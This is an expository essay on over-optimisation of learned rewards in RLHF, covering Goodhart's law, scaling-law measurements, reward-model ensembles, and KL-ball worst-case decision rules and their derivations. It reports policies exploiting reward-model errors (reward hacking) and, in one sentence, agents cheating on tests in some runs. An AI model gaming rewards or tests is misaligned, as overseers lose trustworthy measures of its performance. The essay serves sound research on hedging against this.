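# Worst-case expectations over a Kullback-Leibler ball of reward models as a hedge against over-optimising a learned reward

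## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised too hard?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model towards qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the second model's scores. Those scores are the *learned reward*, which much of the literature calls the proxy. Training never uses the *true reward*, which is the quality the designers want.

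Training that increases the learned reward usually improves the true reward at first, but past some point the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One proposed hedge, from robust decision theory, is to choose the behaviour that does best under the worst plausible reward. Whether this could work depends a good deal on how over-optimisation happens.

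### Fitting a reward and training on it

The recipe, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, starts from a prompt $x$ and two responses, of which an annotator picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links that choice to a reward $r$:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

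Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice $r$ is a language model that outputs a single number.

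The model in training is the *policy* $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models this way to summarise Reddit posts, and they subtracted a charge from each score:

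$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the *policy KL penalty*, weighted by $\beta$. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of that log-ratio. For two distributions $Q$ and $P$ it is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = E_Q[\log(Q/P)]$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy gives a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and training shifts it to long answers 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is

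$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 instead, so KL is not a distance in the everyday sense. A policy that always gave long answers would have a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. If the reference policy never gave long answers, any policy that sometimes gave them would have an infinite KL divergence from it. The asymmetry and the infinite values matter again when the same formula serves a separate purpose, measuring how far apart two distributions over *reward models* are.

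### The first clean measurement

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen over-optimisation with human judges. They trained policies that stayed at varying distances from the reference policy, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation lost those gains, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

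Human labels are expensive, which had kept anyone from measuring the curve carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Because the gold model costs little to query, they could measure the gold reward at every stage of optimisation.

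They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, one draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of this procedure is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a thousand draws amount to about 6 nats and sixty thousand to about 10. The other way was reinforcement learning, mostly with the policy KL penalty switched off. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward followed

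$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how fast that improvement erodes.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero gain at twice that value, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Beyond that point, the formula puts the trained policy below the one it started from. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so anyone watching only the training log sees steady progress.

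These formulas are curve fits without a derivation, and the second has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training. However, the best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, still held when the experiment was later extended to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than roughly 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, so the same KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When the team added a KL penalty on the policy, it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at any given KL, though they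 warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The main limitation is that a gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out a further gap in real training, between the labels people give and what they want. Reward models may also resemble one another more than they resemble people. If so, a real learned reward could diverge from the true one sooner than it does in these curves.

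### What later work confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which fit the policy straight to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward. Collecting fresh data reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model on the current policy's outputs over four rounds. The reward models became harder to exploit, but for most variants the gains faded after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained in every variant. Their models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters).

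True reward does not always rise and then fall; it can also improve throughout or decline from the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of best-of-$n$ methods, but that claim is easy to read too broadly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample to the general claim: a learned reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere is wrong about every response but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-$n$ does no harm with it. The outcome depends on whether the learned reward's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

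The most substantial revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, the most the policy may diverge from the reference. The $\log M$ part has a neat explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data carry no information about the quality of any other. In a model where qualities are independent draws from a bell curve, the policy can then do no better than pick the best of about $2M$ draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a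 mere 40 per cent.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, since a larger budget risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, since $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992).

A small KL does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the learned reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent, with the logged KL below 0.01. Training logs often average KL per token, so that figure is not directly comparable with the values in nats above. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer,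 with more citations and legalese.

Current models still cheat on tests, at very different rates. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of December 2026, agents using the four newest models cheated in between 0.8 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and 18.6 per cent (Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen) of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

### Why searching for the best score finds the errors

Suppose two responses have equal true quality, and a learned reward is off by +1 or −1 on each, independently and with equal probability. The average error on either response is zero. But there is a three in four chance that at least one error is +1, so the response with the higher score has an average error of +0.5. With ten responses, the average error of the highest-scoring one is very nearly +1. Choosing the maximum creates this bias. An *AISC team report* from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme,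 proves more generally that even if a proxy is right on average for every fixed action, it overestimates the action that maximises it. How much caution is enough depends partly on how large this error gets in realistic cases.

This effect alone explains why the true reward falls short of the score, but not why it would decline. Gao and colleagues showed that if quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, selecting for a higher score raises both in proportion to their variances, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. They suspect that the true reward falls mainly because optimisation leads the policy to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then produce answers so long that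 the extra length no longer improves them.

Similar problems can arise when a learned reward's errors vary more for some actions than for others. The *AISC team report* simulated this case and found that moderately high scores were a better sign of quality than extremely high ones, because extreme scores mostly reflected large errors.

### Holding many reward models instead of one

A single reward model gives a number for every response, even those it has learned nothing about. The obvious improvement is to use an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points or on different samples of the comparisons. The score is presumably well supported by the data where the models agree, and closer to a guess where they disagree. The Bayesian counterpart is a *posterior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function given the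 comparisons. Either one can supply a *nominal distribution* $P$, the best available set of beliefs about the reward. $P$ will still have blind spots, because every member of an ensemble can share the same failure, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes.

A distribution over reward functions is of little use if one simply averages over it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy's expected reward under any such distribution equals its reward under the mean reward function. Averaging an ensemble therefore amounts to using a single reward model, and the disagreement among its members has no effect on the result.

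The *AISC team report* shows that maximising expected reward under the correct posterior avoids the selection error entirely, because that posterior already discounts suspiciously high scores. But any $P$ we can compute is an approximation that depends on a chosen prior. It is a proxy for the correct beliefs, so maximising expected reward under it brings back Goodhart's law at the level of beliefs about the reward.

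The remaining option is to treat $P$ as a good guess that could be somewhat wrong. One would consider every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of $P$ and choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. This caution may rule out real improvements along with false ones. Would planning for the worst case near $P$ help?

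## What is the worst-case rule, and why measure distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence?

The worst-case rule is older than reward models. It applies whenever someone must choose an action $a$ whose loss $L_a(\theta)$ depends on an unknown $\theta$, and whose best beliefs about $\theta$, the nominal distribution $P$, may be somewhat wrong. When $\theta$ is a reward function, the action is a policy, and the loss is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. For each action, one finds the largest expected loss under any distribution $Q$ within KL divergence $C$ of $P$. The rule is to take the action for which that number is smallest:

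$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a}\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le C} E_Q[L_a(\theta)]$$

The distributions that satisfy the constraint form the *KL ball*, and $C$ is its *radius*, measured in nats. The divergence here is between two sets of beliefs about $\theta$, not between two policies.

Suppose $\theta$ has two values, equally likely under $P$. A bold action has a loss of 0 under the first value and 10 under the second, while a cautious action has a loss of 6 under both. With $C = 0$, the only permitted $Q$ is $P$, and the rule reduces to minimising ordinary expected loss, the criterion that Leonard Savage derived from axioms in 1954. It selects the bold action, which has an expected loss of 5. Raising the probability of the second value from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the two actions equal. This change corresponds to a divergence of only 0.020 nats, so the rule selects the cautious action at any larger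 radius. At a radius of 0.37 nats, the second value can have probability 0.9, which gives the bold action a worst-case expected loss of 9.

Once the radius reaches $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), $Q$ can put all its weight on the bad value. The rule is then Abraham Wald's minimax, which ranks each action by its worst possible outcome. But KL is infinite when $Q$ gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under $P$, so any finite radius, however large, covers only the possibilities that $P$ contains.

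### From Wald to the KL ball

Wald's 1950 book gave the first axiomatic treatment of robust statistical decisions, as a game against a malevolent Nature that sees the chosen action and then picks the worst $\theta$. Watson and Holmes (2016) review this history in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* and object that the approach is extremely pessimistic because it ignores evidence about which values of $\theta$ are plausible. Most later proposals keep the game but restrict Nature's choices.

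Bayesian statisticians also studied robustness. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, conceded that "any opinion (so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable", even though a strict Bayesian has exact beliefs and so no need for robustness. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers examined how conclusions vary as the prior ranges over a neighbourhood, such as all mixtures of 95 per cent of the original prior with 5 per cent of another distribution. Interest faded when faster computation let people fit much more flexible models.

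A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg prompted the worst-case rule in economics. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and a second holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the $100 prize is for red or for blue. No single probability explains both choices, since red and blue in the second urn would each need a probability below one half.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility* (1989) resolves this by allowing a set of priors and valuing each option under the least favourable one. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, a bet on either colour has a worst-case value of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. Their axioms require the set to be closed and convex but don't otherwise determine its shape or size. If the set contains only one prior, the rule is the same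 as Savage's.

Control engineers, meanwhile, had a working version of the rule. They already knew the best way to steer a linear system disturbed by independent, normally distributed noise. Peter Whittle let an adversary shape the noise, within a bound on its variance, and showed that standard recursive algorithms could still compute the best control. Starting in 2001, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent combined the two approaches by using a KL ball around an approximating model as the set of priors. They solved the problem for linear dynamic systems with normal noise. In 2013, Thomas Breuer and Imre Csiszár extended the solution to practically any $P$. The worst member of the ball is a *tilted distribution*, which is $P$ reweighted by an exponential of the loss.

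Watson and Holmes brought the method to applied statistics, with a shorter proof and an argument for KL in particular. They also changed its purpose, using it mostly as a diagnostic. They fit the model, find the best action, then increase $C$ to see how soon another action becomes better. They start from the observation that a wrong model can be harmless for one decision and ruinous for another. For example, a normal distribution fitted to enough exponential data will give a good estimate of the mean, but its estimate of the probability of landing in some interval may be badly off. They therefore put the ball around beliefs about only the quantities that enter the loss.

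### A vaccine and a screening programme

The first application is an invented policy problem from the health-economics literature. A government must decide whether to fund a vaccine or keep the status quo, in which patients see a doctor and take over-the-counter drugs. The model has 28 uncertain parameters, including the vaccine's efficacy and take-up, and converts health into money at £21,000 per quality-adjusted year of life. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss but a wider spread of losses. At a very small radius, vaccination comes to have the lower worst-case expected loss.

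The flip is unsurprising. For small $C$, the worst-case expected loss exceeds the ordinary one by about $\sqrt{2C}$ times the standard deviation of the loss, so when two actions are nearly tied, the one whose loss varies more always falls behind first. When Watson and Holmes replaced the worst distribution near $P$ with random ones centred on $P$, vaccination never became the more probable winner. They concluded that the choice was stable under that kind of error, and that whether to trust the model depends on the context.

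The second application uses real data from a breast-cancer screening trial. The decision is at what age to start screening healthy women and how often to repeat it. The model follows each woman from disease-free to a hidden early stage, then to clinical disease or death. The loss is 0.001 units for each screen and 1 for each tumour that screening misses. Under the fitted model, the best schedule starts at 59 and repeats every 15 months. Small radii were again enough to change the best schedule, this time to starting at 55 with the same interval. For scale, the paper equates about 0.008 nats with reassigning 2 per cent of the probability, and 0.3 nats with 10 per cent.

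Random perturbations also changed the best schedule, but they favoured less screening, whereas guarding against the worst case had favoured more. Unless the random distributions stayed very close to $P$, the schedule that was most often best started at 59 and screened only every 18 months. Under the fitted model, this was the worst of the six schedules compared. Neither result offers much guidance on when women should be screened, since the paper gives no justification for the cost ratio of 1 to 1,000 on which the best schedule depends.

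The example illustrates a distinction drawn by Joseph Kadane and Cidambi Srinivasan. A problem is *decision robust* if small changes to the model leave the same action on top, and *loss robust* if they leave that action's expected loss roughly unchanged. Screening is loss robust without being decision robust, because the schedules perform so similarly that almost any change reorders them, but choosing the wrong one adds little to the expected loss. With a learned reward, people should presumably care more about loss robustness, since a slight change in beliefs does no harm if it replaces one good policy with another, but a good deal if it turns a policy's high expected reward into a low one.

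### The case for KL

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow many other neighbourhoods, so the choice of KL needs a separate justification. It is partly a matter of convenience, because the worst distribution has an explicit form under $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ but must be found by numerical optimisation if the arguments are swapped. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ also has a natural interpretation as the average extra log-loss from predicting with $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$.

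KL does not change if one relabels the unknown, for instance by measuring a cost on a log scale. This is a sensible requirement, but every measure that averages a convex function of the ratio $Q/P$ meets it. Watson and Holmes call these measures $g$-divergences. A small KL also limits how far probabilities can move. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{C/2}$ within radius $C$ (the 2015 preprint of their paper reverses the inequality). A radius of 0.02 therefore allows a shift of at most 0.1, which is the shift needed above to stop the bold action from being chosen.

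Their main argument is a coherence theorem, adapted from earlier work by Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Holmes and Stephen Walker on updating beliefs. It concerns a variant of the rule called the *multiplier form*, in which the adversary may move as far from $P$ as it likes but pays a fixed price of $1/\lambda$ per unit of divergence:

$$\max_{Q}\ \left\{E_Q[L_a(\theta)] - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, D(Q\|P)\right\}$$

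Suppose the loss is the sum of two parts, one from each half of the data. We can find the worst distribution in one step from the total loss, or in two steps by finding it for the first half and then using the result as the new centre for the second half. Coherence requires both methods to give the same distribution, however we split the data. The theorem is that KL is the only $g$-divergence, up to a constant factor, that guarantees this.

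It is easy to see why KL passes. Tilting multiplies $P$ by $e^{\lambda L}$, and $e^{\lambda L_1}e^{\lambda L_2} = e^{\lambda(L_1+L_2)}$, so the order and grouping make no difference. To show that nothing else passes, the proof takes a $\theta$ with only two values and writes down the condition for each optimum. For the routes to agree, the derivative of $g$ must satisfy

$$g'(xy) = g'(x) + g'(y) - g'(1)$$

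for all positive $x$ and $y$. Among continuous functions, only a logarithm plus a constant does so, and that makes $D$ the KL divergence.

The theorem compares KL only with other $g$-divergences, so it does not rule out alternatives such as the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the values of $\theta$ are. It also assumes a fixed penalty per unit of divergence, not a fixed radius. For a single action and a single $P$, each radius corresponds to a penalty, but the correspondence changes with both, and two successive moves of radius $C$ do not in general add up to one move of radius $C$. The theorem therefore supports the fixed-radius rule only indirectly.

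Peter Grünwald, a specialist in Bayesian inference with wrong models, raised a related difficulty in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses* (2016). He finds worst-case reasoning sensible when the loss depends on unknown parameters, as in the vaccine problem, but strange when it depends on data that have already arrived, about which no uncertainty remains. The coherence theorem is about losses of this second kind, which add up over observed data. Grünwald also noticed that one of the paper's examples, estimating a median without a full model, switches from the worst distribution in the ball to the best one without really explaining why. His criticism leaves the rule intact for uncertain rewards but weakens the main reason for building it on KL.

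### Axioms for the multiplier form

Economists arrived at KL separately, by listing conditions, or axioms, on a person's choices and proving that anyone who meets them chooses as if following a certain formula. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini did this in 2006 for *variational preferences*, in which an adversary incurs a penalty that depends on the distribution it chooses. Setting the penalty to zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The worst-case rule over a fixed-radius KL ball therefore satisfies their axioms, as does the same rule over any other closed convex set.

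Tomasz Strzalecki (2011) found that the extra condition that singles out a penalty proportional to KL is Savage's Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. The Ellsberg choices violate the principle, but Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses a version in which the two are compatible. As Lanzani explains in an earlier draft, people in his model obey the principle when they bet on an urn's composition, and when they bet on the colour of a ball once they know the composition. They may violate it when they bet on the colour without knowing the composition, as in Ellsberg's case.

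So the axioms, like the coherence theorem, favour the multiplier form over a fixed radius. There is also disagreement about what kind of doubt the axioms represent. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent argued that the conditions of Maccheroni and Strzalecki express doubt about the prior, meaning the weights on a family of models. Hansen and Sargent had originally turned to robust control because they worried that the models themselves were wrong.

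Doubt about the weights is a large part of the problem for reward models, so the axioms fit rather well in this respect. They do not help with the further worry that none of the candidate reward functions is right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci, addresses the economic counterpart of that worry. It separates "structured" models, which have some scientific motivation, from "unstructured" ones, which only represent ways the structured models could fail. Lanzani credits this work with the first axiom-based criterion that accounts for misspecification. The criterion includes Hansen and Sargent's original rule as a special case.

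Axioms can show that a rule is consistent, but not that it performs well. Lanzani considers someone who faces the same choice repeatedly. Lanzani's criteria are that, in the long run, the person gets at least the payoff that minimax guarantees if the models are wrong, and has no regret if one of them is right. Neither expected utility nor Hansen and Sargent's original robust control meets both. Both are met when the degree of caution depends on a likelihood-ratio test, so that it falls when the models explain past outcomes well and rises when they do not. This is an argument against fixing the level of pessimism at the start.

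### The published replies

*Statistical Science* printed Watson and Holmes's paper with several comments and a rejoinder. The most sceptical comment was *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, by the Bayesian statisticians Robert and Rousseau (2016). They liked the method for choosing between two or a few options, but doubted that it extends to a continuous range of actions. This doubt matters here because policies vary continuously.

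They also complain that the least favourable distribution depends on the action, so each action is judged under a different set of beliefs, chosen to make it look bad. They could accept this as a way of testing an action but not as a way of finding one. It runs against the usual Bayesian order, in which beliefs come first. The objection is somewhat weaker for policies, because policies can randomise. Expected reward is then linear in the policy as well as in the beliefs, and under mild conditions a minimax theorem guarantees a single distribution in the ball against which the robust policy is optimal. One can therefore read the rule as ordinary maximisation under one pessimistic set of beliefs, though finding those beliefs requires solving the whole problem.

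Their other main complaint seems to me harder to answer, if one may put it in terms of a calculation instead of a principle.

Suppose we estimate a number under squared-error loss, and after $n$ observations the posterior is a narrow bell curve around $\hat\theta$ with variance $v/n$. Unless $C$ is quite large, the robust estimate is still approximately $\hat\theta$, and its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With $v = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and a radius of half a nat, no distribution in the ball has a mean more than 0.01 from $\hat\theta$. The model could be badly wrong and its estimate off by 1, and the worst-case loss would still be small. Robert and Rousseau say this is probably a "fake impression of robustness". An ensemble of reward models that agree closely but are all mistaken would give the same impression.

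Glad and Hjort (2016), in *Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards*, regard a ball drawn around a finished posterior as partly ad hoc. They suggest building a layer of extra uncertainty into the model before fitting it, so that the size of the neighbourhood can be estimated from the data. With human comparisons, for example, one might add a parameter for how often annotators favour length over substance, and estimate it along with the reward. This is better wherever it is possible, because it directs the caution at a specific error. However, someone has to think of the error first, and over-optimisation tends to exploit errors nobody anticipated.

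The remaining criticisms concern the size of the neighbourhood around a model. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong leaves little of value to say about the decision. By contrast, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) criticises robust decision analyses in practice because their models often rest on strong assumptions and the neighbourhoods around them often relax those assumptions only modestly.

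## How is the worst case computed?

The worst-case rule involves infinitely many distributions, but with a KL ball the calculation comes down to finding one number. Let $J$ be a policy's expected reward under a reward model drawn at random from $P$. For any single reward model, $J$ is just the average score of the policy's responses, so its spread reflects only the uncertainty about the reward. The worst-case value of the policy is the lowest mean that $J$ can have within the ball:

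$$V(C) = \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le C} E_Q[J]$$

### Deriving the tilted distribution

It is easiest to start with the multiplier form, writing $\eta$ for the price per nat (the $1/\lambda$ of the previous section). The adversary then minimises $E_Q[J] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Since the divergence is itself an average under $Q$, the two terms combine:

$$E_Q[J] + \eta\, E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q}{P}\right] = \eta\, E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q}{P\,e^{-J/\eta}}\right]$$

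The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it sums to $Z = E_P[e^{-J/\eta}]$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ fixes this and gives the tilted distribution $Q_\eta = P\,e^{-J/\eta}/Z$. In terms of $Q_\eta$, the adversary's total is

$$E_Q[J] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\eta) - \eta\log Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $Q = Q_\eta$, so the tilted distribution is the least favourable one. Watson and Holmes prove the result in much the same way. Tilting moves weight towards the reward models under which the policy does badly. If one model scores the policy a point lower than another, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$.

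Now bring back the radius. For any $Q$ in the ball, the divergence from $P$ is at most $C$, so the same identity gives

$$E_Q[J] \ \ge\ -\eta\log Z - \eta C$$

This holds for every positive $\eta$, which means that each $\eta$ supplies a lower bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|P) = C$, because $Q_\eta$ is then in the ball and attains it. The worst-case value is therefore the best of these bounds:

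$$V(C) = \max_{\eta>0}\ \left\{-\eta\log E_P\!\left[e^{-J/\eta}\right] - \eta C\right\}$$

This is called the dual formula in optimisation theory. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) also derives it, but to reweight spans of text within training responses rather than to reweight reward models.

In finance, the same quantity is called *entropic value-at-risk*. *Optimal Portfolio Problem Using Entropic Value at Risk* (2014) describes it as a worst case over a KL ball of radius $-\ln\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a tail probability. Most of that literature uses losses, but *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses rewards, and substituting $C = -\ln\alpha$ into its version gives the formula above.

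In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) solve the reverse problem of finding the distribution closest to $P$ among those that give $J$ some lower mean $b$. The solution is again a tilted distribution, so the radius can also be read as the smallest change in beliefs that would lower a policy's expected reward to a given level.

### The price of a nat

Write $\lambda = 1/\eta$ for the strength of the tilt. As $\lambda$ increases, the mean of $J$ falls at a rate equal to its variance under the tilted distribution, and the divergence from $P$ grows at $\lambda$ times that variance:

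$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_{Q}[J] = -\mathrm{Var}_{Q}(J), \qquad \frac{dC}{d\lambda} = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{Q}(J)$$

(The appendix to Watson and Holmes's preprint has a different expression for the second rate because it differentiates the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$.) Dividing one rate by the other gives $dV/dC = -\eta$. So at a given radius, $\eta$ is the rate at which expected reward falls per additional nat of divergence. A large $\eta$ corresponds to a small ball and a gentle tilt.

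With a fixed radius, one chooses $C$ and the calculation determines $\eta$, which differs from policy to policy. With a fixed price, one chooses $\eta$ and the radius varies. The fixed-price value is simply

$$-\eta\log E_P\!\left[e^{-J/\eta}\right]$$

with nothing left to solve for. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) prefers a fixed price for this reason, since a fixed radius would require a separate search for the multiplier at every candidate solution.

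Fixing the KL penalty coefficient instead of the radius is convenient, but the coefficient's effect depends on the units of reward. If we multiply every score by ten, the worst-case values at a fixed radius also grow tenfold and the ranking of policies stays the same. With a fixed coefficient, the same change makes the rule far more pessimistic, as if we had divided the coefficient by ten. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model have a natural unit, but scores from an ensemble whose members have been rescaled may not.

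The two forms also give different values at the same $\eta$. The fixed-penalty value is the mean of $J$ under the tilted distribution plus the adversary's penalty, which is $\eta$ times the divergence, while the fixed-radius value is the mean alone. A policy can therefore look acceptable under a fixed penalty and poor under the corresponding radius.

### When the reward is normally distributed

Suppose that $J$ has a normal distribution under $P$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The logarithm of $E_P[e^{-J/\eta}]$ is then $-\mu/\eta + s^2/2\eta^2$, and the quantity to maximise becomes

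$$\mu - \frac{s^2}{2\eta} - \eta C$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\eta = s/\sqrt{2C}$. At this value, the two deductions are equal, and together they come to $s\sqrt{2C}$:

$$V(C) = \mu - s\sqrt{2C}$$

The worst case is a lower confidence bound, equal to the mean minus a number of standard deviations set by the radius. A radius of half a nat subtracts one standard deviation, and a radius of two nats subtracts two. At about 1.35 nats, the bound is the fifth percentile of $J$.

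$J$ is exactly normal, for example, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as accuracy and politeness, and the uncertain weights are normally distributed. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the formula for this linear case and credit it to Hu and Hong. The worst distribution is also normal, with the same spread as $P$. Only the average weights change, in the direction that lowers the policy's expected reward most for a given divergence. If a policy relies heavily on a feature whose weight is poorly known, most of the change is in that weight.

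If the multiplier $\eta$ on the KL divergence between reward-model distributions is fixed rather than the radius, the corresponding value is $\mu - s^2/2\eta$, which penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation. Doubling a policy's standard deviation $s$ doubles its penalty under a fixed radius but quadruples it under a fixed $\eta$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the fixed-$\eta$ form to the reward for each response. It takes $\eta$ from the coefficient of the policy KL penalty, so the weight on the variance needs no separate tuning. The resulting reward approaches the ensemble mean when $\eta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\eta$ is near zero.

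### The first sliver of radius costs most

The vaccine example in the previous section relied on this formula as an approximation for small radii. It works for almost any distribution because, when the tilt is weak, $\log E_P[e^{-\lambda J}]$ is close to $-\lambda\mu + \lambda^2 s^2/2$, which is the expression for a normal distribution, and only the mean and variance matter. Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, prove the resulting expansion:

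$$V(C) = \mu - s\sqrt{2C} + o(\sqrt{C})$$

The last term is an error that becomes negligible relative to $\sqrt{C}$ as the radius shrinks. They state the result for losses, with a plus sign, and show that the coefficient on $\sqrt{C}$ cannot be smaller.

The worst-case expected reward falls fastest near zero radius, because a square root is infinitely steep at zero. With $s = 1$, increasing the radius from 0 to 0.01 nats lowers it by 0.14, while increasing the radius from 0.99 to 1.00 lowers it by only 0.007, about a twentieth as much. Even a small radius therefore lowers the worst case appreciably, unless the reward models already agree about the policy.

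*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the matching approximation for the weights. With rewards in place of losses, a reward model with weight $p_i$ and score $J_i$ has a new weight of about

$$p_i\left\{1 - \sqrt{2C}\ \frac{J_i - \mu}{s}\right\}$$

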